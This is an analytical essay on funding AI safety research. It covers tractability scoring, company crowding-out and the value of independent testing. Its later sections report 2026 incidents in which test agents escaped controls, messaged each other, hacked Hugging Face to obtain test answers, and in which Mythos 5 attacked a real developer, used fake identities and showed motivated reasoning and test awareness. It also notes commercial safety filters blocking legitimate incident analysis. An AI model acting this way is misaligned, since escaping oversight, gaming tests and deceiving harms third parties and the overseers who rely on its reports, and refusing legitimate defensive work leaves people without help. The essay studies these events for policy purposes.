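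Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, partly defends neglectedness. Kwa thinks tractability varies by a factor of only 100 to 1,000 in practice, while 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scores cover a factor of a million. If so, a large enough gap in spending will outweigh any plausible difference in tractability.

Lizka warns that people can exploit this assumption, even by accident. An applicant could broaden a project's description to include huge problems it will barely affect. If importance rises 1,000 times and the evaluator assumes that tractability can fall by at most 100 times, the project looks ten times better, though the grant would pay for the same work. A proposal that presents a new chatbot filter as a step towards preventing every AI catastrophe could benefit from this mistake.

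Arepo objected that 80,000 Hours treated $8 billion of annual US government spending on climate change as a point against working on it. In reply, 80,000 Hours suggested counting money and people separately, with effective resources equal to the square root of funding × talent. If funding quadruples while the number of researchers stays the same, effective resources double. Under the logarithmic rule, the next researcher is then worth as much as before, but the next dollar is worth only a quarter as much. On this model, heavy company spending on computing is a reason to doubt a grant for more computing, but not a grant that trains researchers.

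*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) replies that many critiques apply to informal versions of the framework rather than to the formula. The formula is true by definition, but only because its tractability term includes everything in dispute, including set-up costs, thresholds and hopeless research. *ITN framework* reports that MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder made this more explicit in 2022 by replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which measures how existing work affects the value of further work and allows for constant or increasing returns.

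### What 53 experts thought $10 million could do

A funder can avoid some of these problems by asking researchers directly what an extra grant would achieve. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated at least one area. They used a five-point scale to say how far they agreed with two statements about each area they knew:

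- **Importance:** solving its main challenges and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk that AI causes more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an additional $10 million or so over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. The table shows the top five areas, with the number of ratings in brackets.

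| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the new abilities of larger models | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
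| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

With so few ratings, the exact order means little. One more importance rating of 3 would have dropped the top area to joint fourth. The sixth area, detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, has firmer support, with 16 ratings on each question and little disagreement. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because they had fewer than three ratings on at least one question. These included every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, so their absence doesn't show that experts thought them unimportant. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody could check whether respondents favoured their own fields.

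The promise score has no separate term for neglectedness. In 80,000 Hours' formula, tractability is the progress from a percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness converts that into progress per dollar. The survey's tractability question already specifies a sum of money. A respondent who knew that companies had spent $1 billion on an area, and believed this had reduced returns, should have given it a lower rating. A funder who then divided the promise score by existing spending would count the effect of that spending twice.

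The survey does not show how many respondents allowed for company spending in their scores. Defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions ranked 51st of the 76 scored areas, and robustness to small hostile changes in a model's input ranked 65th. Both are reliability work, so heavy company spending may have lowered their scores. But only four people rated each area, and they also gave both middling marks for importance. Respondents gave high scores to tests for dangerous abilities, although companies already run such tests. O'Brien and colleagues still consider that work underfunded relative to its importance.

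The tractability statement also leaves out what companies would do over the same two years. A respondent could strongly agree that $10 million would bring progress on monitoring agents, even if companies were about to make the same progress. A funder who uses the scores still has to estimate what would happen without the grant. The scores are also a poor guide to how much areas differ. Agreeing twice as strongly with a statement does not mean expecting twice as much good, and the highest score is less than five times the lowest, whereas the logarithmic rule can produce a hundredfold gap.

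The ratings are more useful for judging whether an area is neglected for a good reason. Among the areas that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do little work on, multi-agent safety rated well. Three parts of that field ranked in the top 11, with six or seven ratings on each question. Safety by design did worse. Building verifiable AI systems, which falls under it, ranked 45th and divided respondents more than any other area. Respondents gave these ratings well before AI models began writing long security proofs for ordinary software, so some might now be more optimistic.

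A low score can also mean that $10 million is too little. On average, respondents rated controlling access to AI models and securing their interfaces 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this and similar security work needs larger, multi-year programmes. If so, a government that can afford such a programme should not reject the area because of its promise score, but a funder with only $10 million probably should.

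## Do companies spend less when governments spend more?

A company that learns of a public project on a problem it already works on may cut its own budget for that problem, leave it unchanged or raise it. The grant's input additionality, meaning how much it adds to total spending, depends on this response. Estimates of marginal returns usually leave the response out by treating company budgets as fixed. Economists have studied it for decades, mostly in other industries.

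### A company with a target

In the simplest model, a company pays for reliability work until the benefit of one more unit equals its cost. Call that amount S*. A public project then does an amount of work g, and a share θ of it replaces work that the company would have done itself. The company still wants the same amount in total, so it pays only for what is missing:

s = S* − θg

where s is the company's new spending. Total spending is s + g, so the grant raises it by (1 − θ)g.

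If S* is $100 million, g is $20 million and θ is 0.8, the company cuts its budget by $16 million and the total rises by only $4 million. If the company was spending nothing, it has nothing to cut, and the total rises by the full $20 million.

The $4 million pays for the part of the public project that was of no use to the company. That part could be wasted work, such as tests of a model nobody runs any more, or it could be what the public most needed, such as tests for harm to people who aren't customers. Either way, the company's product is no more reliable than before, because the company stopped at the same target. Tsoy's travel agencies similarly collected less safety data because their provider had collected more.

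Published work can replace the same effort at several companies. If five companies would each have spent $16 million on the same defence, one $20 million public project lets them cut a combined $80 million. Total spending falls by $60 million, so input additionality is negative, yet every company has the defence. Whether this is a good outcome depends on what the companies do with the savings. They might move their engineers to another safety problem, or to making their models faster.

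Economists studying charity found a similar result. In 1983, Peter Warr showed that when several people voluntarily pay for something they all enjoy, moving income from one of them to another doesn't change the total they give. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian generalised this in 1986 and worked out its limits. If two neighbours each give $50 a year towards street lighting, and the council taxes each of them $10 and spends the $20 on lighting, each neighbour gives $40 instead and the street is no brighter. The council does add some light if it taxes people who were giving nothing, or takes more from a neighbour than that neighbour was giving.

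Governments raise most of their money from people who pay nothing towards AI safety, so we shouldn't expect the result to hold exactly for safety grants. Unlike the neighbours, who care about all the light in the street, a company gains mainly from research that helps its own products, so θ can be well below 1.

Public work can also make a company's own work more worthwhile. If each unit of public work raises the company's target by κ units, then

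s = S* + (κ − θ)g

With κ at 1.2 and the other numbers as before, the company spends $108 million and the total rises by $28 million. Crowding out becomes crowding in once κ is larger than θ. A public test that shows customers which agents cheat might have this effect, because a company could then win business by making its agents more honest. A finished defence would probably have the opposite effect, since a company could install it and stop working on the problem.

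*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019), a study of defence research, suggests several ways public money might draw in private money. It may pay for a laboratory or training that a firm can reuse on its own projects, help a firm that cannot borrow enough, or produce knowledge that other firms build on. Help with borrowing is probably the least relevant to the largest AI developers, because a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue rarely lacks the cash for a modest safety project.

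### What happened in other industries

For AI safety, any values of θ and κ are guesses. The closest evidence comes from studies of government research subsidies in other industries, where economists have compared what firms spend with and without support.

*Assessing the Effect of Public Subsidies on Firm R&D Investment* (Alonso-Borrego, Forcadell and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 77 studies published since the mid-1960s. About 60% found that subsidies added to firms' own research spending, an effect called crowding in. The others found that subsidies replaced this spending, had no clear effect or had mixed effects. This count gives weak and strong studies equal weight, and it doesn't show how much firms added.

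Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole were less favourable in their 2000 survey, *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, which found 35 years of evidence ambivalent. According to Alonso-Borrego and colleagues, the survey also criticised nearly all the research up to the end of the 1990s for largely ignoring how governments choose whom to support. An agency that picks the most promising firms will pick many that were about to spend more anyway. If subsidised firms spend $12 million each and other firms spend $10 million, the subsidy seems to have added $2 million per firm. But if the subsidised firms would have spent $11.8 million anyway, the subsidy added only $200,000.

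Later researchers tried harder to deal with this problem. Dimos and Pugh (2016), in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, combined 52 of their studies, all published since 2000, using meta-regression, a statistical method that pools results while allowing for differences in samples and techniques. They rejected the idea that subsidies crowd out companies' own research spending, but found no evidence that subsidies substantially increase it. On average, a firm that received $1 million seems to have spent it on research and kept its own research budget about the same.

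Dimos, Pugh and colleagues (2022) estimated in *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies* that each additional $1 of public support, whether through tax credits or subsidies, leads firms to spend 7.5 cents more of their own money. A $1 million subsidy would raise total research spending by about $1,075,000. The estimate comes from only the nine studies that reported results in a suitable form, and it is much less certain for tax credits than for subsidies.

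They also corrected for publication bias, which arises when researchers and journals prefer striking results. They found none in the tax credit studies. They found a modest bias towards positive effects in the subsidy studies, and it had grown over time. Early subsidy studies tended to report crowding out, sometimes of the whole subsidy. Dimos and colleagues suspect that this finding was novel at first, and that researchers looking for something new later favoured the opposite one. If so, a simple count of studies partly reflects which findings were considered interesting when they were published.

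### Wars as a natural experiment

The most favourable estimate comes from defence. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) found that a 10% increase in government funding for firms' research leads to 5–6% more privately funded research. Their data covered 26 industries in OECD countries from 1987 to 2009, and French firms from 1980 to 2015.

Researchers needed changes in public funding that were unrelated to how promising an industry's research was. Wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government provide these, because they shift a country's defence research budget for political and military reasons. Some industries receive far more of this money than others. When the United States increased defence research after the attacks of 11 September 2001, aerospace stood to gain far more than textiles. If private research then rises most in the industries that depend most on defence money, after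 allowing for worldwide trends in each industry, the funding probably caused the rise.

One objection is that aircraft makers may have spent more on research because they expected the government to buy more aircraft. Moretti and colleagues therefore looked at defence spending other than research, such as ordinary purchases and military pay. This spending should also rise when demand for military products rises, but in the working paper it had no clear relationship with private research. Moretti and colleagues don't claim to have ruled the objection out completely.

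The working paper estimates that each public dollar adds $6 of private research spending in industries across the OECD, and that each public euro adds €0.85 at individual French firms. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply a 95% range of roughly $1.40 to $10.60 for the industries and from slightly below zero to about €1.80 for the French firms. The French result on its own is compatible with public funding adding no private research spending.

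### Why $6 and 7.5 cents can both come from careful work

Much of the gap between these figures comes from the conversion of percentages into money. Economists often estimate an elasticity, which here is the percentage change in private research when public funding rises by 1%. To get from there to dollars, we multiply:

extra private dollars per public dollar = elasticity × (private spending ÷ public spending)

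The same elasticity therefore gives a larger figure where public money is a smaller part of the total. The table applies the formula to four cases. The spending ratios for the OECD industries and the French firms follow from the published estimates.

| Case | Elasticity | Private ÷ public spending | Extra private spending per public dollar or euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moretti and colleagues, average OECD industry | 0.518 | about 12 | $6 |
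| Moretti and colleagues, US aerospace in 2002 | 0.518 | 1.24 | $0.64 |
| Moretti and colleagues, French firms | 0.119 | about 7 | €0.85 |
| Dimos and colleagues, subsidies and tax credits | 0.015 | 5 | $0.075 |

In American aerospace, where the government paid for nearly half of firms' research, the elasticity behind the $6 figure implies only 64 cents.

Applying these percentages to AI would be risky. If companies spent $1 billion on robustness and governments spent $10 million, an elasticity of 0.518 would imply that each extra public dollar brings in $52 of company money, which hardly anyone would believe. The estimate comes from industries where public money was a much larger share of the total, and it probably doesn't hold where that share is tiny.

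The elasticities also differ by a factor of more than 30 between the top and bottom of the table. One reason may be that studies of single firms measure only how the subsidised firm responds, while studies of whole industries also include other firms that build on the subsidised work or do less because they can copy it. Moretti and colleagues think that knowledge spreading between firms could explain why their OECD figure is higher than their French one.

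Correcting for how governments choose recipients moved the two sets of results in opposite directions. In the studies that Dimos and colleagues pooled, methods that dealt with selection tended to give smaller subsidy effects, as expected if agencies pick firms that would have spent more anyway. In the defence study, the corrected estimates were larger than the simple ones. Moretti and colleagues suggest that governments may have supported industries where private research was weak, which would make the money look less effective than it was, and that data errors could also have lowered the simple estimates. For a safety funder, simple estimates could be too high if it backs the busiest topics, or too low if it backs the ones companies are abandoning.

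Private spending can take years to respond to a grant, so an evaluator who looks only at the year of the grant may miss the response. Alonso-Borrego and colleagues cite one study in which private spending responded after an average of three years, and others in which most of the response came within one or two. They also point out that firms that have won subsidies before are more likely to win them again. These firms may be good at writing applications for projects they would have paid for themselves, or they may be doing long, risky projects that need several rounds of support. The surveyed evidence doesn't settle which is more common.

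Dimos and colleagues found some evidence that subsidies have less effect on high-technology firms, though only two of their four methods showed it. In *Heart of Darkness*, David and Hall complained that this field seldom provides the theory needed to interpret its results. In the model with θ and κ, for example, a firm's budget can stay the same whether the firm ignored the public work or that work replaced some of its projects and made others more attractive. A study that finds no change in the budget can't distinguish between these cases.

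### Higher pay or more researchers?

Higher spending does not necessarily produce more research. Salaries may make up most of a research project's cost, and training a researcher takes years. The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that US government research funding had gone partly into higher pay for scientists and engineers, because their number could not grow quickly enough to meet the extra demand.

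In a hypothetical field, companies employ all 100 qualified researchers and pay each of them $200,000. The government then offers universities $5 million to hire people in the same field. If nobody new can enter the field, employers bid against each other until pay reaches $250,000. The companies still spend $20 million, but this now pays for only 80 researchers, and the other 20 move to universities. The field still has 100 researchers. An economist who looked only at the companies' budgets would find no crowding out, even though the companies employ a fifth fewer researchers.

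If enough people can move in from other fields, pay stays at $200,000, the universities hire 25 newcomers and the companies keep all 100. Moretti and colleagues found signs of this. After public funding rose, the number of research workers rose by much more than their average pay, perhaps because people moved from other industries or countries. The evidence comes mostly from their simpler comparisons. When they used defence budgets to isolate the effect of public money, the French industry data showed a similar pattern, but the estimates for OECD industries and individual French firms were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

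For AI safety, the answer probably varies by topic. A project on filtering chatbots can recruit from a large pool of software engineers, but a project on a model's internal workings may have to hire from a small group whom companies also want. In that case, the grant might do little except move people out of companies. That could still be useful if they work on something the company would never have assigned them.

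The effect can also reverse over time. A grant for doctoral students at first takes up the time of a few experienced supervisors and may leave companies with fewer people to hire. Four or five years later, it has added to the number of qualified researchers. Alonso-Borrego and colleagues report that David, Hall and Toole regard this supply of trained people as one of the main ways public funding can increase private research in the long run.

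### From subsidised firms to university grants

Nearly all of this evidence is about money that governments gave to firms, whereas many safety grants go to universities. Crowding out would work differently in the two cases. A firm that receives $1 million for a project it had already planned can immediately spend its own $1 million on something else. A university grant gives a company no money, so the company will cut its own work only if it expects the university to produce something usable soon enough.

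A company that plans to release a model in three months is unlikely to wait for a three-year academic project. It might wait for work that is nearly finished, or stop looking into a question once a good answer is published. θ is therefore likely to be lower for university grants than for subsidies to firms, and lowest for slow or basic research. Since firms mostly didn't cut their budgets even when the government paid them directly, they seem unlikely to make large cuts in response to university grants.

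But the evidence for crowding in doesn't apply here either. The $6 figure covers only government money for research that firms carry out. When Moretti and colleagues also counted funding for universities and other bodies outside business, they found no significant effect on firms' research spending. An effect may still exist in some fields, but this result gives a safety funder no basis for expecting companies to add $6, or even 7.5 cents, for each dollar that goes to a university.

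A British grant may also affect the research budgets of American companies. The defence study found that when public research funding rose in one country, private research in the same industry abroad generally rose too. But when foreign firms spent more of their own money, private research at home either didn't change or fell. Moretti and colleagues suggest that publicly funded research may be more basic, or come with a duty to publish, so that foreign firms can learn from it. By that reasoning, a British grant for open research on how models deceive people is more likely to lead American companies to spend more on research than a grant for a tool that one British firm keeps to itself.

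None of these studies can show whether a company would have found the same result. If a university team and a company both keep their full budgets and discover the same defence in the same month, input additionality is 100% but output additionality is close to zero.

### An argument about warning signs

In 2026, some effective altruists applied the substitution model to AI safety as a whole. They argued that companies do as much safety work as their commercial interests justify, so a funder who pays for work that a company would have produced within a few months saves the company money without improving safety. In their view, a funder who wants to improve safety has to change how much safety work is in companies' commercial interests, for example by supporting campaigns for stricter laws, or pay for work so different from the companies' own that it replaces none of it.

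According to the same argument, public reaction to visible AI failures worries companies and makes governments readier to act, so safety work increases. When failures become rarer, the worry fades and the work slackens, so an outside funder who prevents some failures also removes some of the pressure on companies. As a result, even a grant that adds to safety at first may have little effect in the long run.

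How much a grant adds to total safety spending depends on how much companies cut their own spending in response. Suppose companies spend $100 million a year on safety, ten failures a year make the news, and each extra $10 million of safety work prevents one of those failures. A public funder then adds $30 million.

| How companies react | Company spending | Failures a year | Rise in total spending |
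|---|---|---|---|
| They don't react | $100 million | 7 | $30 million |
| They cut $5 million for each failure that disappears | $90 million | 8 | $20 million |
| They cut $90 million for each failure that disappears | $73 million | 9.7 | $3 million |

Cuts in companies' own spending can offset most of the grant, but not all of it. If they offset all of it, failures would not fall, and companies would have no reason to cut. The grant is nearly useless only if companies react very strongly to small changes in the number of failures.

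Some supporters of the argument also think that preventing failures could do harm. They expect AI systems eventually to become capable of taking control from people, after which nobody might be able to correct a failure. They want governments to agree on strict limits before then, and they think a frightening but contained failure could bring this about. A law or treaty might stay in force long after the failure has left the news, so preventing the failure could mean permanently losing that protection. The table omits this effect because it is based on the assumption that safety work falls again as soon as failures do.

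People who make this argument don't apply it to all research. Work on verifying an international treaty, or on very ambitious approaches to alignment, wouldn't prevent many of the failures that companies see today, so it wouldn't remove the warnings those failures provide. The argument's proponents also accept that a funder can reach the same conclusions by carefully estimating what its funding would change, if the estimate includes how companies and governments would react.

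### What happened at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the main example in this debate, and both companies involved have published accounts. The first, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports that an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had altered the public models and datasets on its site, and it did not yet know which AI model was responsible.

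OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that the agents were its own. It said that for the cybersecurity test it had made its models less likely to refuse and had left off the filters it uses in its products. The agents found a way onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers, and broke in to get them. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

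According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents began to get round the controls on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own network only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face published its disclosure. The agents also used login details they found on the internet to enter accounts on other companies' services.

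The aftermath fits the claim that visible failures lead to more safety work. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers, executives and others pressed OpenAI hard to publish a full account. OpenAI shut down the prototype and tightened the controls on its research systems, accepting that this would slow its research. Its plan covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident handling. OpenAI hasn't said what this will cost or how long the strictest controls will last, so the size of the reaction is unknown.

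### Do companies heed the warnings?

The weeks before the attack suggest that warnings don't reliably lead to action. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were probing the company's internal network, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI investigated the next day, found that agents had gained control of the service, and took it offline. It then fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July.

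OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response, and reports that the leaders responsible for incidents didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time. If companies barely react to small failures, a grant that prevents small failures removes little pressure. The argument would then apply mainly to failures serious enough to make the news. Those failures also harm other people, and nobody can ensure that they are bad enough to frighten companies but not bad enough to be disastrous.

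Another part of OpenAI's account gives the argument some support. OpenAI concludes that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it hadn't applied them to this test. A public grant to invent a better monitor would probably not have prevented the attack, because the problem was where OpenAI chose to use monitors. But that also means the grant would not have removed the warning.

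Much publicly funded safety work also makes failures easier to see. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's tests caught Claude Mythos deceiving a software developer. Research can also help people understand such warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the attack mainly as a security problem, and later as a case of models turning to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Someone who holds the later view will want to change how the models learn as well as repair the software that let the agents out. OpenAI brought in two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour, which it could do only because people outside the large companies had already built up the necessary skills.

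Even if companies eventually cut their own work by nearly as much as a grant adds, the grant protects people until they do. If companies take two years to adjust, the $30 million a year in the example prevents up to three failures a year for those two years, which may cover several generations of AI models.

Finally, a company may respond to a failure more narrowly than the public would want. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, it first used leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models, and has invited others to apply. That helps defenders who join before they are attacked, but a small hospital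 or town council that has never heard of the programme would face the same filters, and its difficulty might never make the news.

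## What can public money add where companies already spend heavily?

A company usually solves reliability problems for its own products, and it decides how to test the solutions and how much to disclose. A public funder can set different terms. The best case for grants in areas where companies already spend heavily depends on those terms, because without them a grant may do little more than add another team to a problem that many are already working on.

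### Who chooses the tests

A company can mislead its customers without publishing anything false. Suppose a chatbot passes seven of ten reasonable tests. If the company publishes only three of the passes, every published result is true, but readers learn nothing about the failures. An outsider who picked three of the ten tests at random would find at least one failure about 71% of the time.

A company may also overlook evidence by accident, and preparing for an outside review can help it find what it missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of records. Staff found a fourth incident in those records in August, while gathering material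 for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

METR isn't a government body, so independence doesn't always require public money. Companies can also test their rivals' models, as Anthropic did when it ran simulations to look for harmful behaviour by agents built on models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But a company has an interest in how its rivals score, and a nonprofit may depend on donors with ties to the industry. A public body has a better claim to neutrality if it doesn't rely on the companies for money or computing.

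A grant for independent testing should let the researchers choose the tests and publish the results without the company's approval. They also need access that the company cannot withdraw after a bad result, which Britain does not guarantee. In September, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had, for the first time, released a model without first giving it to the institute. The institute had published an embarrassing report on the previous version, Mythos 5, a month earlier, though the timing doesn't prove a connection. The institute had tested Mythos 5.1 by October, too late for the results to delay its release.

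### An incident in a government test

The embarrassing report concerned the institute's own tests of cyberattack skills, run from 25 to 28 July 2026. Agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards. It later reviewed 122 runs and found 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious was the attempt to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. The project never accepted the code, and the institute (AISI, 2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

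During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the project's developer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's October analysis, asked whether this was an honest mistake. They took the summary that an agent keeps of its own work during a long task and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the developer was a real person with no part in the test. They then did two things with each version of the summary:

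1. They let the model continue the task in a simulation with no internet access.
2. They separately asked it whether continuing would harm a real person.

With about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would do harm, but even with all 16, it kept attacking in every run. When the summary also explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The model often gave poor reasons for treating the developer as simulated, and these always supported the conclusion that let it continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task.

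Other models had similar problems. In 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in at most 8% of runs, and two never did.

Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day, 23 October. It counted nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct in the worst case "a severe form of dishonesty".

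Both analyses found that newer Claude models behaved much better, but they differ on why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have helped, while the institute cannot rule out that the newer models recognised the test. When Järviniemi and colleagues examined Mythos 5's reasoning in simulated challenges, it mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of them. The newer Anthropic models mentioned this possibility much more often.

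### What the institute added

Some of this evidence would have existed without the institute. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July, five days before the institute's first report. Anthropic's September assessment also found that Mythos 5 was too ready to treat real targets as simulated. Anyone who only wanted to know whether the model could behave this way could have learned that from the company.

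The institute's comparison of rival companies' models is a clearer example of what public money adds. The institute ran the same scenarios on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with their safeguards off and their full reasoning visible. It had already tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted these simulated attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Companies can test each other's products, but they rarely give a competitor this kind of access.

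The institute also published a less flattering explanation of the newer models' good results. Anthropic gains if customers believe its training has fixed the problem. Someone deciding how far to trust a newer Claude model should be more cautious after reading both analyses than after reading Anthropic's alone.

The institute still depended on Anthropic in several ways. It built its simulations with Petri, a testing tool Anthropic had released openly. Anthropic's Opus 5 ran the scenarios and classified the results, even though it was one of the models under test, so any blind spots it has could have affected the whole comparison. The two organisations also discussed their findings as they worked. Above all, the institute had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. It could suggest training was to blame but could not test the idea, and it recommended that researchers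 with that information investigate.

We should also count the risk that the institute created. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described the incident as the institute accidentally attacking other companies with the models' safety filters off. The institute accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. Some of its challenges also contained mistakes. According to XenoSpectrum, the instructions prohibited using the network that the intended solution required. The institute has since stopped giving agents internet access by default in these tests. A grant for testing dangerous abilities should pay for secure isolation and live monitoring, because researchers may otherwise cause outsiders the kind of harm they are supposed to prevent.

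### Publishing what companies keep to themselves

Publicly funded researchers can tell every developer about a problem that a company might have fixed in secret. They can also publish their failed attempts, which companies have little reason to do, so that others don't repeat them.

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities can no longer compete with companies at the frontier and should concentrate on judging research and keeping it open to challenge. It also identifies the main obstacle, that universities find it increasingly hard to examine or reproduce the results of models that companies own. A grant that requires only a published paper doesn't remove this obstacle. If a company withdraws a model six months after a team tests a defence on it, other researchers can read the paper but can't repeat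 the experiment.

The grant should therefore also require the team to publish its code, its test data and, where possible, results on a model that other people can keep running. For work that could help attackers, the funder can let the team warn affected developers first and publish once those developers have had time to respond. If the details would still be dangerous then, openness is a weak reason to fund the work.

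Openness adds little where companies would have published anyway. Petri is one example, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is another. The report runs to more than 80 pages and covers the company's monitoring of its own models and the limits of its evidence. But Anthropic decides what to redact, and even a long report can leave out what an outsider most needs to know.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) found such a gap in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and risks. In 43% of the company's automated behaviour checks, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, signs inside the model suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour,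 so readers could not tell how far to discount its good results. A public grant could pay for that estimate, but only if Anthropic let the researchers examine the model's internals, because with access to the chatbot alone they would have to guess when it was treating a situation as a test.

### Small buyers, public services and open-weight models

Large developers mostly work on problems that affect many of their customers, so small organisations with unusual needs may have to wait. Suppose a tool that checks a chatbot's medical advice would cost $2 million to develop and be worth $5,000 to each of 1,000 small clinics. No clinic would pay for it alone, although together they would gain $5 million.

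That doesn't yet justify a grant, because a software firm could develop the tool and sell it to each clinic for $3,000, making $1 million. The grant makes a difference only if something prevents this. For example, the clinics might be unable to tell a good tool from a bad one, so the firm would have to spend $3,500 on visits and demonstrations to win each customer. Even at a price of $5,000, it would then lose $500,000. A public body that clinics already trust might avoid much of the selling cost by offering the tool for free.

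Public services are a more promising case, because governments control some of the data that researchers lack. Strauss and colleagues blamed missing records for part of the shortage of research on AI in everyday use. A government could give researchers the records from chatbots in its own hospitals and councils, if privacy law and its contracts with suppliers allow it. The grant should require that access to be in place before the work starts. Otherwise, the team may spend the first year of a three-year project negotiating for data.

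Users of open-weight models can't count on the developer to correct problems later, and they can retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Private money has begun to reach this area. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per project in credits for Tinker, the company's service for retraining models. Its suggested topics include safeguards that survive retraining, ways to remove hazardous material from training data, and how much more harm people could do with a released model than without it.

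A company's credits pay for computing, but not for a researcher's salary. A government could pay the researchers and let the credits cover their experiments, in which case both contributions might be necessary.

Small users won't benefit if a tool needs expensive computers or expert staff. So a grant for coverage should require that some of the intended users try the tool, and should pay someone to maintain it after the research ends. The grant would fail if users ignored the tool, or if they all switched to a large developer's product that already included something as good.

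### Common tests and trained people

Buyers can compare products more easily when everyone uses the same tests. But each company would prefer a test that suits its own product, and none wants to pay the full cost of one that also helps its rivals. *We have no science of safe AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, says AI lacks an established framework for managing risk like those in other safety-critical industries. It recommends that governments lead the work on standards.

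Companies sometimes supply shared tools, and the institute used one of them. A publicly funded test is most likely to add something if no single developer controls it and it covers several companies' models. The researchers should keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, since a company can train its model on any question it has seen.

This upkeep can matter more than the original design. In the institute's simulated challenges, 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs included a statement by the model that its software tools were returning fabricated results. Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the original incident for a similar reason. A grant that pays to build a test but not to maintain it might produce one that stops working when the next model arrives. A standard can fail even sooner if no company, buyer or regulator agrees to use it.

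Public money can also train researchers whom companies would not have trained. A company has reason to teach its staff the skills its own products require, but some of the benefit goes to their next employer. Suppose a government funds 20 doctoral students in AI reliability, 12 of whom would have found other funding for the same work. The programme then adds eight people to the field. If six of them join AI companies, only two become outside experts.

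The other six may still do useful work, but companies might have been willing to pay for their training. The grant could include placements at public bodies and jobs for some graduates to increase the number of independent testers. It would add little if the university used the money to replace its existing scholarships. It could also train people for the wrong work, because the students will take several years to graduate, and by then AI systems may be doing many of the tasks they learned.

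### Mainstream reliability as a hedge

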